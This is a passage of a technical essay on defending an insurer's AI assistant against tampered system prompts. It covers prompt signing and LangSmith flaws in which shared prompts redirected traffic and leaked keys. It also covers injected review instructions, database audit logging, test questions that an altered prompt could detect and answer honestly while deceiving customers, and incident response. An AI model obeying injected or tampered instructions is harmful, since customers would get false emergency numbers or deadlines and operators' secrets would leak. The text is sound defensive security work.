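Several designs for AI agents refuse the request when verification fails. In *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (2026), for example, an agent can use a tool only if software has verified its instruction template. Refusal makes sense for an agent that releases payments or company reports. At the insurer, however, it would turn away about 1,667 conversations an hour, and anyone who could damage the row could shut down the assistant.

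The insurer therefore keeps a signed copy of the last approved record on each server. If the database record fails, the application runs the same five steps on the copy and uses it if it passes. This is as safe as loading the record from the database, because the copy must meet the same conditions, including the minimum version. An intruder therefore cannot keep an outdated emergency number in use by damaging the newest record.

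If the copy fails too, the assistant stops, and the chat window shows a fixed message, stored in the application's code, with the claims phone number. Running the assistant without its instructions would be worse than having no assistant, because it might guess at deadlines and cover.

The application also uses the copy when the database doesn't respond, but the two cases need different alerts. An outage alert should go to the operations team. A bad signature should alert the security team immediately, because it means that someone or something has changed an approved record.

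### Text added after the check

The signature covers the stored prompt before the application fills in the customer's details and adds passages from documents. Any of this added text can contain an instruction for the model, as SQLBot's glossary did, and the signature will still be valid. Peh also lists template variables as an attack route that signing doesn't block.

What the insurer does with each piece of added text depends on who can write it:

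- The application chooses the type of policy from a fixed list, so nobody can add wording there.
- Customers can edit their own names. The application limits the length, removes line breaks and puts the name in the user's message, where an instruction has only a customer's authority.
- Brokers write passages about their opening hours and services. These go through the same approval as the rest of the prompt, and the release system signs them with it.
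- The approved storm notices are in a signed list. The switch that turns one on is unsigned, but it cannot add any wording.

The document passages in the prompt change with every question, so the insurer cannot sign the finished prompt in advance. The insurer has to control who can edit the documents and limit what the model can do if it follows an instruction in one.

The request can also change after it leaves the application. *AEX* (2026) proposes adding signatures and hashes to model APIs so that a customer can detect when a company between it and the provider has altered a request. Customers can't adopt such a scheme alone. The survey *From Models to Services* (2026) describes three methods for verifying a provider's work that need the provider's cooperation, one of which can detect a changed prompt. The only method in the survey that customers can run themselves compares a service's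 answers with those from a reference copy of the model, and the insurer doesn't have a copy.

### A prompt that redirects the model's traffic

The insurer signs the model settings because a prompt record can do more than instruct a model. LangSmith, LangChain's service for testing and monitoring AI applications, includes a public library of prompts that applications can download with the `pull_prompt` function. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2582* (2026), the downloaded record can contain stored program objects and model settings, which the function turns back into working parts of the application.

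One of those settings is the web address where the application sends its model requests. An attacker could publish a useful prompt with their own server as the address. An application that loaded it might send the attacker its system prompt, retrieved documents and the access key for its model provider. The record could also read secrets from the application's environment if the developer had switched on a certain option.

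The flaw, CVE-2026-45134, has a severity of 7.1 out of 10. The software wrongly treated a stranger's prompt like one from the developer's own organisation. Custom addresses are themselves a legitimate feature, useful, for example, to a company that runs its own models. Version 0.8.0 of the Python software and version 0.6.0 of the JavaScript software block public prompts unless the developer sets `dangerously_pull_public_prompt` or its JavaScript equivalent. OSV advises developers to review the prompt itself before setting this option, because trusting the account that published it is not enough. The main LangChain package had the same flaw, which version 0.3.30 fixes, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2555* (2026).

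LangSmith had a similar problem earlier. In 2024 the security company Noma found that someone could publish an AI agent with a hidden proxy, a server that relays traffic and can read it. The Hacker News reports that anyone who tried such an agent sent their messages, uploaded files and OpenAI keys through the attacker's server. The proxy could also alter the model's answers, according to Hackread's *AgentSmith Flaw in LangSmith's Prompt Hub Exposed User API Keys, Data*. Noma named the flaw AgentSmith, and it received a severity score of 8.8.

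LangChain fixed AgentSmith on 6 November 2024, eight days after Noma reported it, and added a warning for users who copy an agent with a custom proxy. Neither company found evidence that anyone had exploited it. LangChain said the problem was limited to public sharing and did not affect private agents.

The 2026 fix does not remove a related risk from private prompts, because the new option does not apply to prompts from a developer's own organisation. OSV warns that someone with a leaked LangSmith key or a team member's account could add a malicious prompt to that organisation, and the application would load it without further warning. OSV recommends treating prompts as "executable configuration" and reviewing them like code.

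An attacker could realistically steal an account. Miggo Security's *Hack the AI Brain* describes a different LangSmith flaw, fixed in December 2025, that let an attacker take over a logged-in user's account if the user visited a malicious website. The stolen login token worked for only five minutes, but that is probably long enough to replace a prompt. LangChain found no evidence that anyone had used this flaw either.

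Signing protects against this kind of theft if the operator keeps the signing key outside the registry, because the thief could save a malicious prompt but could not sign it. The application has to verify the record before turning it back into program objects, since the harm can begin during that step. If a function downloads and rebuilds a prompt in one call, the application cannot verify the record in between, so the operator would need to download the raw record first.

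The insurer avoids most of this risk by storing only plain values in its records. The application's code contains the model provider's address, and the record can only specify a model from an approved list. Even a correctly signed record therefore cannot redirect customers' conversations to another server.

### Research on signed prompts

Recent studies of signed prompts mostly deal with prompt injection, so they offer only indirect evidence about tampering in a database. Peh divided each prompt into signed segments, or fences, and labelled each as trusted or untrusted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were then asked to rate restaurant reviews, some of which contained an instruction to give a top score. Without fences, 260 of 300 such instructions worked, compared with none when fences were used.

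The signatures probably did not cause that improvement. Peh also told the models to ignore instructions in untrusted segments, and separate software, not the models, checked the signatures. Peh tested that software on only one forged fence, which it rejected. The experiment is better evidence that clear labels help, at least against one simple kind of injection. It also shows that signing adds little delay, since creating and checking two fences took 2.24 milliseconds per request, while the models typically took about five seconds to answer.

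Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, extend signatures to instructions that an agent writes for itself while working on a task. Each new instruction carries a signed link to the one it came from, and it gets only the permissions that the earlier instruction, the tool and the organisation all allow:

new permissions = earlier instruction ∩ tool ∩ organisation

An instruction created this way can never have more rights than the one before it. If the insurer's assistant started without access to other customers' policies, no chain of further instructions could give it that access. The rule ensures this whatever the model does, but someone still has to write sensible permissions at the start.

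The measured results are harder to assess. Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system detected every attack in six categories, with no false alarms and 1.8% overhead. They don't say how many attacks they tried, and they left the full details for a later appendix. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, and the system builds on the MACAW platform.

Researchers also differ on where to put the check. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework that places integrity hashes in the model's context, alongside the text. Peh argues that models should never do cryptographic checks, because they predict likely text and cannot reliably do exact calculations. The insurer follows Peh's approach and keeps the signature out of the model's context.

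Dhekne's tests are the closest to the insurer's problem, although they used simple Python objects instead of prompts. The software behaved as predicted in all eight, rejecting four changes and accepting the four that its design could not detect. The tests are mainly useful as a model for the insurer's own. On a test system, the insurer can change one word of a signed prompt, swap two brokers' records, remove a signature, sign a record with the wrong key and delete the newest versions. The application should reject the bad record each time and alert the security team.

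### Attackers who can defeat the check

An intruder who controls the application server can get around the signature check without forging a signature, by removing the check, replacing the public key, or changing the prompt between the check and the call to the model. Dhekne and Peh both exclude this case from what their systems protect against. The insurer has to protect the server by other means, such as limiting who can log in and rebuilding it regularly from approved code.

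Controlling the signing process gives an attacker just as much power. *Resolving the Correct Library* (2026) describes a check on the shared code that programs load, and acknowledges that the check would accept malicious code if someone got it signed and approved. An intruder who takes over the insurer's release system could likewise use it to sign a prompt containing a false emergency number.

The insurer can make this harder by keeping the private key in a key management service, which signs documents on request and never releases the key. An intruder could then request signatures only while they controlled the release system, and the service would log each request. Peh recommends using separate keys for test and live systems and replacing the keys in everyday use every 30 to 90 days. During a key change, the application has to accept both the old and the new public key until the release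 system has re-signed the current prompts.

For stronger protection, the application could require a second signature, which the reviewer makes with a key stored on a hardware device. An attacker who took over the release system would then still need the reviewer's signature to publish a false prompt. The reviewer would have to sign every release by hand, which is manageable for one or two a day. The second signature would not help if the reviewer overlooked a deadline changed from thirty days to seven, because the false prompt would then have both valid signatures.

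## Detecting an altered prompt and restoring the approved one

Any trail left by a modified prompt depends on whether the target audits its database, keeps versions of its configuration and watches for anomalies, Kiledjian argues, and the documentation for PostgreSQL and Amazon's cloud supports this. Kiledjian disputes a statement by CodeWall, the start-up that reported breaking into McKinsey's assistant Lilli, that "a modified prompt leaves no log trail". CodeWall is nearly right about a database that still has its default settings. Without a trail, the insurer might learn of tampering only from a customer's complaint.

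### What PostgreSQL records

PostgreSQL can log the SQL commands it runs, but the setting that controls this, `log_statement`, is `none` by default, according to PostgreSQL's *Error Reporting and Logging*. With that setting, the log records commands that fail but not an intruder's successful UPDATE of `prompt_config`. CodeWall's agent learned from error messages over fifteen attempts, so a similar attack on PostgreSQL would probably leave a record of the attempts but not of the change itself. CodeWall does not say which database Lilli used.

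If an administrator sets `log_statement` to `mod`, PostgreSQL logs each INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE that a program sends, including the values. By default, each line starts with only the time and a process number, so the administrator has to add the account name. Kaarel Moppel of the database company Cybertec points out that `mod` checks only the type of command the program sent. If a program sends a SELECT that calls a function, and the function updates a row, PostgreSQL logs neither the SELECT nor the update.

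pgAudit, a free extension for PostgreSQL, also records commands inside functions, and it can watch a single table. Once an administrator has installed it, the insurer needs five lines:

```
CREATE ROLE prompt_audit NOLOGIN;
GRANT INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE ON prompt_config TO prompt_audit;
ALTER SYSTEM SET pgaudit.role = 'prompt_audit';
ALTER SYSTEM SET pgaudit.log = 'ddl, role';
ALTER SYSTEM SET pgaudit.log_parameter = on;
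```

Nobody can log in as `prompt_audit`. The role determines which commands on the table pgAudit logs, namely any that the role would have permission to run. The fourth line makes pgAudit also log changes to table definitions and permissions. The fifth adds values that a program sends separately from the command. Without those values, the log could show that someone changed the prompt but not the new text.

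The insurer's new permissions make this log easy to monitor. The only normal entries are new rows from `prompt_publish`, so an alert on anything else should almost never be a false alarm.

A trigger, a function the database runs whenever a row changes, can keep a fuller record. The example in PostgreSQL's *Trigger Functions* copies each new, changed or deleted row into an audit table, with the time, the account and the type of operation. The altered text stays in that table even if the intruder later restores the original. The database saves this copy together with the change, whereas pgAudit's log entries can be lost if the server crashes or the log disk fills up at the wrong moment, according to its *Caveats*.

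But the audit table is in the same database as the prompt, and a table's owner can disable its triggers. Devienne (2025) reports doing so without superuser rights in *DISABLE TRIGGER doc wrong?*. At the insurer, nobody can log in as the table's owner, so the main remaining danger is a superuser, who can disable the trigger, delete the audit rows and change the logging settings. pgAudit cannot reliably audit superusers, so the insurer must send its records somewhere else as the database produces them.

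AWS's *Monitoring Amazon Aurora with Database Activity Streams* describes a feed of Aurora database activity that is collected and stored outside the database administrators' control. In synchronous mode, which Aurora offers for PostgreSQL, a session waits until the record is stored. If storage fails, the session continues, and AWS sends a notice that records may be missing. AWS advises against giving database administrators the right to stop the feed. It also warns that turning on the feed restarts every database server in the cluster, so the insurer should do it during planned maintenance.

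### What Amazon's activity log records

CloudTrail, Amazon's audit log, records configuration calls to Bedrock by default, including calls to `UpdatePrompt`, according to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*. Each entry gives the caller's identity, the time and the network address, so CodeWall's claim would be wrong about a prompt stored in Bedrock. CloudTrail records `RenderPrompt` calls only if the operator turns that on, so the default log can show who edited a prompt but not which applications then used it.

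By default, CloudTrail does not log changes in other places where an operator might keep a prompt. AWS's *What are the differences between data events and management events in CloudTrail?* classes changes to an item in DynamoDB, Amazon's non-SQL database, and to a file in S3, its file storage, as data events, which are logged only if the operator turns logging on. CloudTrail also does not log by default the SQL commands that a program sends to an Aurora PostgreSQL database through Amazon's Data API. Even with logging on, AWS replaces the SQL text with asterisks, so the entry could show which account ran a command and when, but not that the command changed the prompt. CloudTrail does not record commands sent over an ordinary database connection, so the insurer needs the database's own log as well.

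Operators can still use CloudTrail to find out who interfered with that log. AWS's *Audit trails* gives the example of an investigator who knows that someone has changed a database's settings and uses CloudTrail to find the user, the time and the new values. The same search can show who turned off statement logging. CloudTrail's free event history covers only 90 days, and a subtle change such as a false reporting deadline may go unnoticed for longer, but operators can pay to keep events for up to seven years.

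XM Cyber's researcher notes in The Hacker News that an intruder with permission to delete stored files or log streams can remove the evidence of an attack on Bedrock. CloudTrail can create a signed file every hour with a hash of each recent log file and the signature of the previous hour's file. Checking the logs against these files shows whether anyone has altered or deleted one, according to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*. Someone has to run the check, and it does not prevent deletion. The insurer should keep its logs in a separate cloud account that its database administrators cannot enter.

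### Comparing the live text with the approved text

Logs are most useful to someone who already suspects a change. To detect changes quickly, the insurer runs a small program every five minutes that compares the newest record for each assistant and broker with the approved copy in the code repository. The program raises an alarm if even one character differs.

At most about 139 conversations start in five minutes, and about three of them would concern burst pipes. About 200 such burst-pipe conversations would start in six hours.

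The application's signature check should reject an altered record, but an intruder may have disabled that check. The comparison program therefore runs on its own server, with its own read-only database account. A missed run also raises an alarm, because an intruder could otherwise prevent alerts by stopping the program.

If an intruder changes the prompt for two minutes and then restores it, a comparison every five minutes has only a 40% chance of catching the change. The insurer can detect such brief changes because its application logs a fingerprint of the prompt with every call to the model. A second program compares those fingerprints with the approved ones and raises an alarm if it finds an unknown one, even if the database row now looks normal. This check also detects an altered copy on a single server, unless the intruder controls that server and makes it log a false fingerprint.

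The release system has to save a new prompt to the repository before putting it in the database, or every release would look like tampering. An intruder who took over the release system could put the same false text in both places, and the comparison would find no difference. The insurer's email system therefore sends the named reviewer a notice of each new version in the database, so a reviewer who never approved it can raise the alarm.

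### Asking the live assistant fixed questions

The second alarm tests what customers get rather than the stored text. A program opens ordinary chats, asks questions with known answers and checks the replies. This can detect problems that the comparison cannot, such as a server that changes the prompt after loading it or a false instruction in a retrieved document.

The number of questions depends on how often the alteration shows. Suppose it would change the answer to a share *p* of the questions that customers ask, and the insurer picks its test questions independently and at random from those. One question misses the alteration with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* questions all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of catching it is therefore

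1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Share of questions that reveal the alteration | Questions needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | About 300,000 |

The last row might describe a prompt that gives a false phone number only to customers in one small village. The text comparison would detect this change within five minutes. No practical test would find it, and a fixed set of questions that never mentions the village would miss it however often the program ran.

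Repeating a question does not count as asking a new one in this formula. The insurer can ask directly about the facts it worries about most. If an intruder changes the emergency number for everyone, one question about a burst pipe should reveal it. The insurer therefore asks 20 questions about phone numbers, deadlines and safety advice every hour, and a fresh random sample of 149 questions once a day. Asking 149 questions every hour would add almost 9% to the assistant's traffic.

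An intruder who recognises the test questions could write a prompt that makes the model answer them correctly and deceive everyone else. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a similar problem with dishonest model providers, who could spot an auditor's unusual questions and send them to the model they claim to be running. Its method therefore uses questions that look like those of real users. The insurer can likewise send its test questions from ordinary customer accounts and vary the wording.

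### Separating tampering from ordinary variation

Models sometimes give different answers to the same question. If the assistant gets 0.5% of its test answers wrong by chance, a daily run of 149 questions has a 53% chance of at least one wrong answer, so raising the alarm for any wrong answer would give the security team a false alarm about every second day. The program should instead repeat a failed question five times in fresh chats and raise the alarm only if at least three of those answers are wrong. Independent random errors would almost never cause three wrong answers, but a false phone number in the prompt normally would.

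Changes at the model provider are harder to dismiss because they last. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 model endpoints every hour for more than four months, sending very short requests and recording the probabilities each model gave to possible next tokens. These probabilities fluctuated even between identical requests, so the researchers looked for lasting shifts in the average. They found about 2.2 likely changes per endpoint per year at one provider, Fireworks, and 0.8 at another, Chutes.

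Hourly checks with this method cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter in the study returned the probabilities it requires. The benchmark also tested changes to models, not to system prompts.

Some changes in a model's answers come from the hardware. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent a fixed set of prompts to models and compared the spread of answers over time. When their monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025, Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. At another provider, DeepInfra, nearly every check of one model in November 2025 triggered an alarm, and an insurer using that service would soon have started ignoring the alarms.

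Leshin and colleagues reduce false alarms by adding up evidence over several checks. In controlled tests, their monitor detected a new model, a new version and several other changes at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a small change in temperature, the setting that controls how much answers vary. At one check an hour, about 30,000 customers would have started conversations with the insurer's assistant during those 18 checks. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes the general problem as limiting both false alarms and missed changes.

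These monitors check for any change in a model's behaviour, but the insurer mainly wants to know whether its prompt is still in force. To find out, the program can send each failed question to the live assistant and, as a control, directly to the same model with the approved prompt from the repository and saved copies of the relevant documents.

| Live text | Live assistant's answers | Control's answers | Likely explanation |
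|---|---|---|---|
| Differs from the approved copy | Wrong or right | Right | Tampering or a faulty release |
| Matches | Wrong | Right | A fault on a server, in a cache or in a retrieved document |
| Matches | Wrong | Wrong | A change at the model provider |

If both give a wrong answer, the problem is still worth fixing because customers are getting wrong advice. But it calls for an engineer to retest the prompt on the changed model rather than look for an intruder.

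### Responding to an altered prompt

Suppose an intruder gets into the application servers, disables the signature check and replaces the emergency number in the database at 14:00. The comparison raises an alarm by 14:05, and staff stop the assistant at 14:20. In those twenty minutes, about 556 conversations have started, about 11 of them about burst pipes. If the signature check had still worked, no customer would have seen the false number, and the insurer could have kept the assistant running while it investigated.

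1. **Preserve the evidence.** The comparison program saves the altered record as soon as it raises the alarm. Staff then copy the database, web server and cloud logs to storage that the intruder cannot reach, and take a snapshot of the affected servers. Nobody should correct the altered row by typing over it. If copying the logs takes more than a minute or two, one person should do it while another starts the next step.
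2. **Stop or restrict the assistant.** Customers see the fixed message with the claims phone number. The insurer also disables `open_claim`, in case the altered prompt was opening false claims. If the intruder had changed only the greeting, restricting the assistant to general questions might be enough.
3. **Restore the approved version.** The release system takes the approved text from the repository, signs it under a new version number and publishes it. The altered row can stay in the table as evidence, because the application loads the highest number. A backup is a worse source, since it may contain an old phone number or the intruder's text. If the intruder may have reached the release system, engineers have to rebuild it and change the signing key first.
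4. **Clear every cached copy.** Engineers rebuild the application servers from approved code, which restores the signature check and removes any prompt held in memory. They also end open conversations, because the model could repeat a false number from its own earlier answer even after the prompt is correct.
5. **Close the route in.** The audit log gives the account and the time of the change, and the web server's log for the same moment may show the request that caused it. The insurer disables the account and fixes the flaw before it reopens the assistant, or the intruder could simply change the prompt again. A quick repair does not complete the investigation. Kiledjian makes this point about McKinsey, which still had to look for similar flaws and check whether anyone else had used this one. The insurer should search its older logs for unknown fingerprints and look for changes to other brokers'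 prompts, documents and user accounts.
6. **Replace exposed credentials.** This includes every password and key on the servers the intruder reached, as well as login sessions and password reset tokens in any database they could read. Afterwards, staff run the text comparison again and ask each server for the emergency number. If everything matches, the assistant can reopen.
7. **Find the affected conversations.** The insurer searches for the altered prompt's fingerprint, since the intruder may have kept the old version number. It then searches those conversations for the false phone number, ignoring spaces and punctuation because the model may have written it in several ways. Because the intruder controlled the servers, the logged fingerprints may be wrong, so staff should also search all conversations from the first sign of the break-in onwards.
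8. **Notify the people affected.** Staff ring the customers who received the false number the same day, give them the right one and ask whether they called the other. Anyone who gave card details needs to contact their bank. The insurer also tells the brokers whose customers were involved. If the intruder could read the chat history, the incident may also be a breach of personal data, with its own deadline for telling the regulator.

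A false reporting deadline would need a different remedy. The insurer would have to write to everyone who received it and accept any claims they had held back because they thought the deadline had passed.
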